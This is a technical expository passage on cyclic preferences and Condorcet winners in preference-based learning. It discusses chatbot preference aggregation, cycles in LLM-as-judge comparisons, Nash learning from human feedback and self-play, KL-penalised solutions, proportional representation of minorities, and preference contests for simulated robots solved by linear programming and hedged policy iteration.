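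Akash and colleagues motivate the Borda target by stating that the MSLR data have no Condorcet winner, but according to *Copeland Dueling Bandits* this is true only with informational users. Akash and colleagues leave open whether a learner can do well with both fixed and changing preferences when those preferences may contain cycles. Dudík and colleagues had already dealt with changing preferences for ordinary duels. Their $\sqrt{T}$ regret bound also holds for fixed preferences, but the best algorithms that assume a Condorcet winner achieve regret proportional to $\log T$ in that case.

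## Chatbot answers judged by many people

The simulated search users shared one set of relevance judgements. Real people who compare chatbots disagree about which answer is better, and they also ask about different things. A chatbot is a policy that adds one word or part of a word at a time to the text so far, and a history is a prompt with its complete answer. Three things vary from one comparison to the next: the prompt $x$, the person $u$ who judges, and the two answers $y$ and $y'$, because language models choose their words partly at random. The probability that chatbot A beats chatbot B is an average over all three:

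$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim A(x),\; y' \sim B(x)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{u \text{ prefers } y \text{ to } y' \text{ as an answer to } x\}\big].$$

The bracket is 1 when the statement in it is true, 1/2 when there is a tie, and 0 otherwise. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* uses the same average, but averages over people first to get the share who prefer $y$ to $y'$, then averages that share over answers and prompts.

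The two chatbots draw their answers independently, but they share the prompt and the judge, so the tighter limit on cycles between independent runs doesn't apply. In a cycle of three chatbots, all three winning chances can reach 2/3 instead of 0.618. Randomness in the answers can cause a cycle on its own if their quality varies like the faces of the three dice. Differences among people can also cause one, and so can differences among prompts.

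### A cycle among people and a cycle among prompts

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job. Answer A is a short recommendation, B lists the arguments on each side, and C asks about the person's circumstances. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, their preferences form the same cycle as those of the three voters in the textbook example.

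For the second cycle, take three fixed models that always give the same answer to the same prompt, and suppose that everyone agrees about the quality of every answer:

| Prompt | Best model | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a program | X | Y | Z |
| Translate a letter | Y | Z | X |
| Plan a meal | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on two of the three prompts, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. If the prompts are equally common, a company that must choose one of these models has no Condorcet winner to pick, although every prompt has a clear best model.

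A policy that can answer each prompt separately avoids this cycle. It gives X's answer to the first prompt, Y's to the second and Z's to the third. It ties with each model on one prompt and wins on the other two, for a margin of 2/3. It also beats the even lottery over the models by 2/3, although that lottery is the von Neumann winner when the company can only choose among X, Y and Z.

This works because the margin between two policies is an average of their margins on the separate prompts,

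$$m(A,B) = \sum_x \rho(x)\, m_x(A,B),$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the frequency of prompt $x$. A policy that uses an unbeaten lottery of answers for each prompt makes every term zero or more. If each prompt has a Condorcet winning answer, the policy can simply give that answer. A trained network has less freedom than this, since training on one prompt also changes its answers to others.

The cycle among people remains because it occurs within a single prompt. It disappears only if the policy can condition on each user's group and users judge the answers to their own questions. The policy can then give each group its favourite answer.

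### Small panels and random rankings

In *Statistical Impossibility*, $m$ labellers each rank the same $n$ answers to one prompt. When no majority vote is tied, some reward function reproduces every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. In a cycle, each answer would need a higher reward than the next, and so a higher reward than itself. Without a cycle, the majority preferences form a ranking, and each answer's position, counted from the bottom, can serve as its reward.

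Cycles are uncommon with three answers. If every way of dividing a large population among the six possible rankings is equally likely, about 6% of divisions produce a cycle. If three labellers each pick a ranking at random, the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or 5.6%.

With many answers, cycles become almost certain. The paper proves that for any panel of at least three labellers with random rankings,

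$$P(\text{some cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}, \qquad P(\text{a Condorcet winner exists}) \approx n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2\rceil},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants and the second formula ignores constant and logarithmic factors. The exponent is −1/2 for three labellers and −2/3 for five. It is −1 for an even number, because ties can also prevent a strict winner. When all rankings are equally likely, three labellers have a Condorcet winner among three answers 94% of the time, among ten about 68%, among a hundred about 26%, and among a thousand about 9%.

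The second formula matters more for choosing an answer. If there is a cycle among bad answers, no reward function can reproduce every majority preference, but the cycle doesn't interfere with the choice if a good answer beats them all.

The results also cover some cases where rankings are not equally likely. In the Luce model, each answer has a positive weight $\lambda$, and a labeller ranks the answers by repeatedly drawing one from those remaining, with probability proportional to its weight. The same rates hold if all weights stay between two fixed positive bounds, even if one answer has a much larger weight than the rest.

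But these cycles come from the small size of the panel. Under the Luce model, a random person prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry model with reward $\ln \lambda$. The population as a whole therefore has no cycle, and the answer with the largest weight is its Condorcet winner.

For example, if one of a thousand answers has a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 1, two thirds of the population prefer that answer to any given rival. Yet it is the Condorcet winner of a random panel of three less than 0.1% of the time, and about 91% of such panels have no Condorcet winner. With 180 labellers, it wins at least 95% of the time, because there are 999 rivals and, by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it fails to win a majority against any given one is at most $e^{-10}$. The theorem fixes the number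 of labellers while the number of answers grows. A developer who collects comparisons of a few answers per prompt from thousands of people is closer to the opposite case, with few answers and many labellers. The paper leaves open what happens when both numbers grow.

The result also depends on labellers ranking at random and independently. Suppose instead that the answers differ only in length, and that each person likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length. With an odd number of people, the favourite of the person with the median ideal beats every longer answer, because that person and everyone with a shorter ideal prefer it. It also beats every shorter answer, because that person and everyone with a longer ideal prefer it. So there is a Condorcet winner however many answers there are and however much people disagree.

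The paper allows a minority of labellers to have arbitrary rankings. In a panel of 101, up to 49 can have them, and the chance of a winner still tends to zero. But with 49, the bound on that chance shrinks only like $n^{-1/51}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about two quadrillion times as many answers.

Real elections look very different from random rankings. *BallotRank* (2026), a voting study, found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, and in 73.62% of 22,309 polls on a free voting website. The polls vary greatly in the number of voters and options, and a tie can also leave a small poll without a strict winner. Neither collection concerns chatbot answers, but both show that we can't predict how often a winner exists from the number of options alone.

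### Cycles in human and model judgements

The best-known human comparisons come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined its votes on a selection of models. GPT-4 beat each of the others, so it was the Condorcet winner, although the votes violated several stronger conditions on preferences.

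An earlier analysis, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), used 33,000 Arena conversations with 20 models. One of its methods found some cycles, including one among three models near the bottom of the ranking. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so each pair had about 174 votes on average. That gives a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, so three models of similar quality could easily appear to form a cycle by chance. The models, from 2023, are also now well out of date. Because each user wrote their own prompt, the votes don't show whether a cycle comes from the people or the prompts.

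Many developers now use a language model as the judge, which is cheaper than asking people. Such a judge can have circular preferences even on a single prompt. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two judges on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. They chose four trios of models and counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences between the three answers were inconsistent:

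| Differences in quality within the trio | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Large, large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large, small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small, large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Small, small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge who tossed a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. The order in which it saw the answers affected at least one of its three choices on more than 96% of instructions. The researchers had each judge compare every pair in both orders and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where the order made no difference, so order was not the only cause.

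Xu and colleagues then averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all instructions for every pair of 20 models. None of the 1,140 trios formed a cycle when the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. A few did when it saw them in a random order instead. With both orders, averaging removed the cycles that the judge had produced on single instructions, although averaging can also create cycles, as with models X, Y and Z.

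The averages did not fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time. Because of such differences, a ranking by win rate against one fixed opponent depended on the opponent. Only a fifth of the models kept the same place with all 20 opponents.

Stronger judges were also more consistent in other measurements. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 2% for GPT-4o's labels on the Nectar dataset, and a higher rate for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Reasoning step by step before choosing made judges less transitive in both studies, although it made them more accurate in the second. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that intransitivity is common, varies between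 models and tasks, and is worse in weaker judges. The judges whose rates are given here all date from 2024 or earlier, so today's models may well produce fewer cycles.

A judge's choices can produce a Condorcet winner even if they are sometimes inconsistent. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), nine language models chose between pairs of patients, and the same patient profile was the Condorcet winner for all nine.

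Two other results involve cycles but don show that they are frequent. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses four sets of cyclic preferences, with 216 to 363 examples each, built to test whether a model could learn a cycle. Researchers created the cycles by switching the criterion from one pair of answers to the next. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles among language models in 51 of 57 exam subjects, but its voters were measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output. It counted a subject if any three of six measures gave a cycle. Cycles are easy to find with three voters and many candidates, much as in the theorem on small panels.

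### Training a model against its own answers

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* shows that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a reward model and no further adjustment, amounts to choosing the answer with the highest Borda score. In the earlier example with five voters, this method would choose B, although a majority prefers A to each other option.

Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024, doesn't use rewards. It trains a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. Two language models then compete, each trying to produce answers that the preference model favours over the other's:

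$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi').$$

The solution is a von Neumann winner, so it always gives a prompt's Condorcet winning answer if there is one. If there isn't one and there are no ties, it mixes at least three answers.

Self-play preference optimization, also from 2024, needs only one language model. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the reward for each is its win rate against the others. Gilbert and colleagues used the same idea when they paid each outcome its margin over an opponent's outcomes, but here the opponent is the current model. Training then makes the winning answers more likely. In its simplest form, the probability of answer $y$ changes from $p_t(y)$ to

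$$p_{t+1}(y) = \frac{p_t(y)\, e^{\eta\, m(y,\,p_t)}}{Z_t},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, $m(y, p_t)$ is the margin of $y$ over the current model's answers, and $Z_t$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A Condorcet winner has a positive margin over any mixture that includes other answers, so its probability rises in every round if the steps are small enough.

In a cycle, however, the latest version of the model may not converge. For example, with the three equal groups who disagree about A, B and C, and with $\eta = 1$, probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% become 49.9%, 23.0% and 27.1% in the next round, which is slightly further from the unbeaten even lottery. This happens in every round. The product of the three probabilities is largest when they are equal, and each round divides it by $Z_t^3$ because the three margins add up to zero. Since $e^x \ge 1 + x$ and the model's average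 margin against itself is zero, $Z_t$ is at least 1, so the product shrinks unless the probabilities are already equal. If the steps are small, the average of the probabilities over many rounds does come close to the unbeaten lottery, as the record does in fictitious play.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, extend the idea to decision processes with many steps. They turn the search for a von Neumann winner into a two-player game in which each player runs a separate copy of the process and sees only their own states. When both finish, the first player's payoff is the probability that a person prefers their history to the second player's. A policy from a Nash equilibrium of this game is a von Neumann winner, so existing methods for solving games can find it.

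If preferences depend only on the final state, the game becomes easier because each player can learn separately, using a method designed for rewards that an opponent may change from run to run. Written answers meet this condition because the final state is the complete text. But the simplest guarantees depend on the number of states, and there are far too many possible texts for them to be useful. Wang and colleagues also show that comparisons by a flawless judge may not reveal which policy has the highest expected reward.

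Some evidence suggests that these methods work in practice. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) cite four studies from 2024 and 2025 and write that methods based on pairwise preferences consistently do better than reward-based ones in short tasks.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

In practice, developers also penalise a model for moving too far from a reference model, usually the version they had before this stage of training. The penalty is $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If both players pay this penalty, the solution of the game satisfies

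$$p(y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \text{ beats } p)}{\tau}\right).$$

Suppose there are two answers, and 51% of people prefer the first. Its chance of beating the model's own answer is 0.01 higher than the second answer's, whatever the current mixture. The penalised solution therefore multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the first answer by $e^{0.01/\tau}$:

| $\tau$ | First answer, if the reference gives it 50% of the time | First answer, if the reference gives it 10% of the time |
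|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 51.0% | 10.4% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 0.001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With a small penalty, the model almost always gives the answer the majority prefers, while a large penalty makes it answer mostly as the reference model does, whether or not people like those answers. The *Statistical Impossibility* paper analyses the limit in which the penalty weight $\tau$ tends to zero, but acknowledges that real training usually stops before it converges, so the model's answers lose only part of their variety.

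The penalised solution can also lose to a rival. In every row of the table, a policy that always gives the first answer beats it. To see how large such a defeat can be, note that the solution is the best reply to itself once the penalty is included. A rival's win rate can therefore exceed one half by no more than the rival's own penalty. For a rival that always gives answer $y$, this means

$$P(y \text{ beats } p) \le \tfrac12 + \tau \ln\frac{1}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

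If the reference model gives $y$ 1% of the time and $\tau = 0.01$, the rival wins at most 54.6% of the time. But the exact wording of a long answer may have a probability of $e^{-100}$ or less, which makes the bound greater than 1 and therefore uninformative.

### What a minority gets

Without a penalty, both ordinary reward learning and Nash learning always give the answer that 51% of people prefer, even though the other 49% prefer a different one. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* objects that this doesn't represent the population, and that a tiny change in opinion can switch the model from one answer to the other. Such a small majority is also hard to measure, because it takes about 10,000 independent judgements to separate 51% from 50% by two standard errors.

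The *Statistical Impossibility* paper, by contrast, presents Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, because it mixes answers when no Condorcet winner exists. But it doesn't mix them in proportion to the number of people who want each one. Suppose the three groups in the earlier cycle have different sizes:

| Ranking | Share of people | Probability of this group's favourite |
|---|---|---|
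| A, B, C | 40% | 50% |
| B, C, A | 35% | 20% |
| C, A, B | 25% | 30% |

A beats B by 0.30, B beats C by 0.50 and C beats A by 0.20. Each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the smallest group's favourite appears more often than a larger group's. An answer can even become less likely when it gains support. If more people come to prefer A to B and nothing else changes, the margin between A and B grows, which raises C's probability and lowers A's.

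#### Proportional answers

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes instead that an answer's probability should be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. Random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite answer, matches these shares exactly. Pairwise comparisons don't always contain enough information to work out the shares. If half of people rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair ties and A is the favourite of half the people. If half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, every pair still ties, but A is nobody's favourite.

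Anyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to every rival, so its share of first choices can't exceed its lowest win rate in the pairwise comparisons. In the example with three unequal groups, the lowest win rates of A, B and C are 40%, 35% and 25%. These add up to 100%, as the shares must, so they are the exact shares. The paper's method works out which shares are consistent with the comparisons and builds a policy close to them. It also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, since a group can make the policy always choose its favourite only if everyone belongs to that group. An adjustable version moves the policy part of the way towards the Condorcet winner.

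A defender of majority rule can reply that proportional answers please fewer people. If 75% of users prefer one answer, always giving it satisfies 75% of them. A proportional policy satisfies only $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$, because it picks answers without regard to who is asking. Each minority user's chance of getting their preferred answer rises by 25 percentage points and each majority user's falls by 25, but there are three times as many majority users. With a 51% majority the difference is much smaller, since the proportional policy satisfies 50.02%.

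The case for proportionality therefore rests on fairness. It is strongest for matters of opinion, where the same people might otherwise lose every time, and weak for matters of fact, where a quarter of people may be wrong. Proportionality based on first choices can also neglect a good compromise. Suppose 49% rank the answers A, B, C, another 49% rank them C, B, A, and 2% rank them B, A, C. Then 51% prefer B to A and 51% prefer B to C, but a proportional policy gives B only 2% of the time.

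Often several answers are acceptable, which makes the conflict less serious. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 107 prompts with three annotators each. On 79.4% of the prompts, at least two of the three accepted more than one answer. In such cases, a rule that picks a single winner discards answers that most people would accept, but people whose favourite loses may still be satisfied with the winner. Pairwise comparisons can't show this because they record only which answer is better, not whether either is acceptable.

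#### Improvement for everyone

*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing a model only in ways that make it no worse for anyone. The method starts from an existing policy and shifts probability from one output to another only when every ranker prefers the second. For each ranker, the new policy then either stochastically dominates the old one or equals it. If there are only two answers and rankers disagree about which is better, the policy doesn't change, and the minority's favourite keeps its original probability.

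The researchers tested this on a simulated robot that travels from a start to a goal, not on a chatbot. Both rankers preferred short paths, but one also wanted the robot to avoid certain regions. The table gives the share of comparisons that each new policy won against the original one:

| Method | Ranker indifferent to the regions | Ranker who wants to avoid them |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising a mixture of the true rewards | 78.7% | 36.2% |
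| Self-play | 96.6% | 40.8% |
| Stochastic dominance | 69.2% | 72.1% |

Only the new method improved the policy for both rankers. Self-play produced a larger gain in the rankers' combined reward, 1.77 standard deviations compared with 1.09. The researchers did not compare the new policies with one another, so the results don't show which one a majority would prefer.

The main difficulty is that any one ranker can block a change. If people rank outputs independently and at random, two rankers agree about a given pair half the time, but ten all agree only 0.2% of the time. With thousands of users, almost any change would make someone worse off, so the policy would stay close to the original model. This would protect minorities, but it would also preserve any fault in that model that even one person prefers to keep.

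## A walking robot judged on three features over long runs

One judge alone can have circular preferences, for instance by comparing things on several features and choosing whichever is better on most of them. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe such a judge for a simulated two-legged robot, the walker. The judge compares two moments of its behaviour on height, speed and stability, and prefers the moment that is better on two of the three. Suppose that each feature is scored from 0 to 1:

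| Moment | Height | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fast | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Stable | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

High beats Fast on height and stability, Fast beats Stable on height and speed, and Stable beats High on speed and stability. The three features correspond to the three voters in the textbook example.

The code for the experiment uses a different rule. It labels each moment by its highest-scoring feature, then ranks high above fast, fast above stable and stable above high. Both rules give the same cycle for the moments in the table, but they can disagree on others. A moment with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 counts as high, and one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 counts as stable, so the code ranks the second above the first even though it is worse on every feature. The experiment therefore tests a circular preference, but not a two-out-of-three rule.

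### Comparing moments instead of histories

Probabilistic dominance compares complete histories, but a robot may run for a very long time with no natural end. Colaço Carr and colleagues define a "Markov decision contest", in which the judge compares single moments. A moment is a state together with the action taken in it. Let $x_A(s,a)$ be the share of time that policy A spends, in the long run, taking action $a$ in state $s$. The margin of A over B is then

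$$\bar M(A,B) = \sum_{s,a}\sum_{s',a'} x_A(s,a)\,x_B(s',a')\,M\big((s,a),(s',a')\big),$$

where $M$ is the advantage of the first moment over the second, like $\varphi$ for histories. Values of 1, −1 and 0 give probabilistic dominance between one random moment from each policy. An optimal policy is one that no rival beats.

Only the share of time the walker spends with each label matters. Suppose it is high 50% of the time, fast 30% and stable 20%. A rival that is always stable beats the high moments and loses to the fast ones, so it wins by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A walker that spends a third of its time on each label ties with every rival. It can do this without randomness by rotating through the labels in a fixed order, because one long run contains many moments, whereas a policy with fixed actions in the dice game could throw only one die per run.

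Comparing moments can give the opposite result to comparing histories. Suppose a robot at a depot can either sort parcels, which is worth 1 per minute, or make a delivery, which takes three minutes. The first two minutes, setting off and driving, are worth 0. The third, handing over the parcel, is worth 5 and returns the robot to the depot. A judge who compares single moments prefers the more valuable one. Always sorting beats two thirds of the moments of always delivering and loses to one third, so it wins by a margin of 1/3. A judge who compares 30-minute histories by their total value always prefers delivering, because it totals 50 and sorting totals 30.

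This example is deterministic. Wang and colleagues, who compare whole histories, note that when preferences follow a utility and the process is deterministic, the von Neumann winner is the policy with the highest utility. Delivering has the highest utility here, but in the contest the policy of always sorting beats delivering and every mixture of the two.

If $M$ were the difference in value, delivering would also win, but the designer would again have to supply numbers. Even then, a judge who compares single moments can't take their order into account. Two policies that spend the same share of time in each state always tie, although a judge who compares whole histories might care that one of them visits the same restaurant twice. A designer could include the whole past in each state, but the number of states would then grow exponentially with the length of the run. Comparing moments suits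 a gait that should be good throughout, but not a task in which dull work leads to a later reward.

### Why memory gives no advantage

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that some stationary randomised policy loses to no rival. A stationary policy's action probabilities depend only on the current state. The rivals include policies that use the full history, as long as their long-run shares exist.

The theorem requires finitely many states and actions and a "unichain" environment, meaning that under any policy with a fixed action in each state, the robot ends up revisiting the same set of states wherever it starts. The delivery robot meets this condition because it always returns to the depot. A robot that can't get up after a fall may not, because under a careful policy it would walk forever if it started upright and lie still forever if it started on the ground. Adding a small chance of restarting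 at every step solves the problem.

Memory doesn't help because the margin depends only on the shares of time, and in a unichain environment a stationary policy can achieve any shares that a policy with memory can. In each state, the stationary policy takes each action in proportion to the time the policy with memory spends on it there, as in the recipe for turning a lottery into a randomised policy. The set of achievable shares is closed and convex, so the minimax theorem guarantees an unbeaten choice, as it did for lotteries over dice.

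### A small program for exponentially many policies

Listing all the deterministic policies is out of the question even with 100 states and two actions in each, but 100 equations are enough to describe which shares of time are possible:

$$\sum_{a'} x(s',a') = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad\text{for every state } s'.$$

The constraints require the robot to be in each state as often as it arrives there, and the shares to be non-negative and add up to 1. Every corner of the resulting set belongs to a deterministic policy, so the set can have exponentially many corners even though few constraints define it. Similarly, a cube in 100 dimensions has $2^{100}$ corners but only 200 faces.

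We also need to check that no rival wins, without testing each one. Let $m_x(s,a)$ be the margin of our policy over the single moment $(s,a)$. Suppose we can find a number $h(s)$ for every state, and a number $\kappa$, such that

$$m_x(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s) \;\ge\; \kappa \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Averaging this inequality over any rival's shares of time cancels the terms in $h$, because in the long run the rival enters each state as often as it leaves it. Our margin over the rival is therefore at least $\kappa$. By linear programming duality, the largest possible $\kappa$ equals our margin against the strongest rival.

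For example, setting $h = 0$ at the depot and on the road and $h = -1$ at the customer's door shows that no rival beats always sorting. The left-hand side is then 1 for setting off and 0 for sorting, driving and handing over the parcel, so $\kappa = 0$.

A single linear program can therefore find the shares $x$, the numbers $h$ and the largest $\kappa$. It has $|S||A| + |S| + 1$ variables and $2|S||A| + |S| + 1$ constraints, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. With 100 states and two actions, that makes 301 variables and 501 constraints. The largest $\kappa$ is always 0, as in any symmetric game.

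The solving time grows polynomially with $|S||A|$, as it does for ordinary problems with average rewards. Colaço Carr and colleagues find this surprising, because contests are more general. Gilbert and Spanjaard had already shown that finding the best randomised plan in a decision tree takes polynomial time, although Colaço Carr and colleagues write that there were no earlier results on the complexity of such problems.

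### Hedged policy iteration

Even this program is too large when there are very many states. Hedged policy iteration finds an approximate solution instead. It starts by giving all actions equal probability, and then repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the long-run shares of the current policy.
2. Give each moment a reward equal to its margin over those shares. Add up the expected future rewards to get a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state.
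3. Multiply each action's probability by $e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$ and rescale, as in self-play for chatbots.

After $K$ rounds, the method averages the shares across rounds and returns the stationary policy with those average shares. As in self-play, the guarantee applies only to this policy, not to the one from the last round.

The sum in step 2 can be finite because a policy's average margin against itself is zero, but the environment must also be "aperiodic", meaning that no policy revisits its states in a fixed rhythm. The delivery robot example does not meet this condition. Against its own shares, always delivering earns −1/3 for setting off, −1/3 for driving and 2/3 for handing over the parcel. The running total goes −1/3, −2/3, 0 and then repeats, so it never settles. An occasional traffic jam that kept the robot on the road for an extra minute would break the rhythm.

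If both conditions hold and $\eta$ is chosen suitably, the largest margin that any rival has over the returned policy, called its optimality gap, is at most

$$4\,M_{\max}\,\tau\sqrt{\frac{\ln|A|}{K}}.$$

$M_{\max}$ is the largest possible value of $M$, and $\tau \ge 1$ is larger when policies take longer to settle into their long-run behaviour. The proof uses the fact that a rival's margin over the current policy equals $Q(s,a)$ minus the current policy's value in state $s$, averaged over the rival's own moments. The update in step 3 keeps this difference small for every action when averaged over the rounds, so no combination of actions can give a rival a large margin.

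With two actions and $M_{\max} = 1$, the formula guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after about 1,100 rounds if $\tau = 1$, and after about 111,000 if $\tau = 10$. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, but $\tau$ may be larger when there are many states.

### Thirteen simulated tasks

Colaço Carr and colleagues tested two neural-network versions of the method, HPI and HPI-Clip, which limit each update in different ways. They used 13 tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with runs of up to 2,048 steps. Eleven were standard control tasks in which $M$ was the difference between two rewards, so there were no cycles. Preferences were circular only in the other two, the walker and a jointed arm whose best behaviour is to trace a circle with its fingertip.

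The baseline was a version of self-play preference optimization (SPPO) by Swamy and co-authors (2024). The measure was the area under the learning curve, which is large when a policy becomes good early and stays good. For the eleven standard tasks, the curve showed the reward per run. For the two circular tasks, it showed the estimated optimality gap, flipped so that higher was better. The researchers trained each method ten times on each task and calculated 95% confidence intervals.

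They report that in 12 of the 13 tasks, HPI's interval "either exceeds or overlaps with" SPPO's, and that the same is true of HPI-Clip. This shows only that SPPO was clearly better in no more than one task, since overlapping intervals don't show that either method is better. The detailed results are stronger evidence:

| Method | Clearly better than SPPO | Intervals overlap | Clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
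| HPI | 8 tasks | 4 | 1 |
| HPI-Clip | 9 tasks | 3 | 1 |

Both methods were clearly better on the two circular tasks. HPI-Clip clearly lost only on the standard version of the walker, which uses rewards.

Much of HPI's advantage over SPPO probably comes from more detailed feedback. SPPO was designed for preferences between whole runs, so it gives every step in a run the same score, the average over the run. HPI scores each step separately. When the researchers averaged HPI-Clip's scores over more and more steps, its performance fell in most tasks and approached SPPO's. The results don't show that HPI would learn faster from a judge who can only say which of two whole runs was better, because such a judge can't score single steps.

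The researchers repeated the tests with preference models trained on 100,000 comparisons drawn from 500 saved runs. With these models, HPI was clearly better than SPPO in 10 of the 13 tasks, and HPI-Clip was clearly better than SPPO in 9. Each was clearly worse than SPPO in one task. But the saved runs came from learners that had used the true preferences or rewards, so they probably included better behaviour than a new project would have available.

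The results for the circular tasks depend on an estimate of the optimality gap. After every 200,000 steps, the researchers tried to train a strong rival. If that rival was weaker than the best possible one, the estimate was too low, so they also looked at the behaviour. As the estimated gap shrank, the fingertip traced a large circle and the walker divided its time more evenly among the three labels. The theorems don't guarantee these results, because the robots have continuous states and the networks only approximate the method.

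### Being best at every point in a run

Only a policy's long-run shares count in a contest. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* sets a stricter standard for runs of a fixed length. Under that standard, an optimal policy must be at least as good as every other policy from every history that can occur, including unfinished ones.

Probabilistic dominance can fail this test even with three grades of history, as the earlier example about the independence axiom shows. Suppose half of all runs end badly before the player chooses. Planning to take the certain middling result wins when policies are compared from the start, but the gamble wins when they are compared at the choice. Each point therefore has a Condorcet winner, but no policy is best at both.

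The paper's condition of consistency rules out such reversals. If B is at least as good as A, then for any distribution C and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\alpha B + (1-\alpha)C \;\succsim\; \alpha A + (1-\alpha)C.$$

The paper proves that if a ranking of distributions over histories is complete, transitive and consistent, some deterministic policy is optimal from every history that can occur. We can find this policy by working backwards from the last action, because consistency means that improving one branch never makes the whole plan worse.

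This result doesn't need a reward function, and it covers some goals that no reward function can express. For example, a doctor might rank treatments by survival rate and use comfort only to break ties. A reward function that gave comfort any weight would let a large enough gain in comfort outweigh a small enough loss of survival, and one that gave it no weight couldn't break the ties. Another such goal ranks every policy with any chance of a given disaster below every policy with none. It ranks the policies that risk disaster only by the probability of disaster, and the others by average score. This ranking would reject the earlier policy with a 1% chance of losing 10,000.

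The paper also shows that a policy can be optimal while using only certain features of the past if preferences depend only on how often each feature occurs with each action, and the current feature and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. In contests, preferences between policies also depend on frequencies, but they can be circular.

### Dominance without a utility function

*A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, a 2025 workshop paper by Drago, Mussi and Metelli, compares policies without choosing a single utility function. It defines one policy as dominating another if it has a higher expected utility under every utility function that agrees with the judge's ranking of histories. The paper proves that when the judge can rank all histories, this relation reduces to stochastic dominance, which compares cumulative probabilities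 from the best history downwards.

In one of their examples, the probabilities of four histories, from best to worst, are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 under one policy and 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 under another. Neither policy stochastically dominates the other, because the first is more likely to produce one of the best two histories and the second is more likely to produce one of the best three. Probabilistic dominance ranks the first policy higher. If one history is drawn independently from each policy, the first policy's is better with probability 0.44 and worse with probability 0.32, a difference of 0.12.

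With a complete ranking, the time needed to check dominance is proportional to the number of histories. When some histories are incomparable, Drago and colleagues require the cumulative comparison to hold for every complete ranking that agrees with the judge's preferences. Just seven histories can have up to 5,040 such rankings, and the researchers conjecture that checking dominance is computationally hard in this case.

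This conjecture appears to be false if we measure difficulty by the number of histories. A group of histories can be the top group in some complete ranking exactly when it includes every history that is better than one of its members. To dominate the second policy, the first must be at least as likely to land in every such group, which is the usual definition of stochastic dominance for partly ordered outcomes. This holds exactly when we can turn the second policy's distribution into the first's by moving probability only from worse histories to better ones. Standard network flow algorithms can check this in time polynomial in the number of histories.

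In the earlier example, one hour for €20 is better than two hours for €30, and three hours for €10 is incomparable with both. A policy that picks the first or third trip with equal chance dominates one that picks the second or third with equal chance, because we only have to move the 50% probability on the second trip to the first. Always picking the first trip doesn't dominate the policy that picks the second or third, because we would also have to move probability from the third trip to the first, and those two are incomparable.

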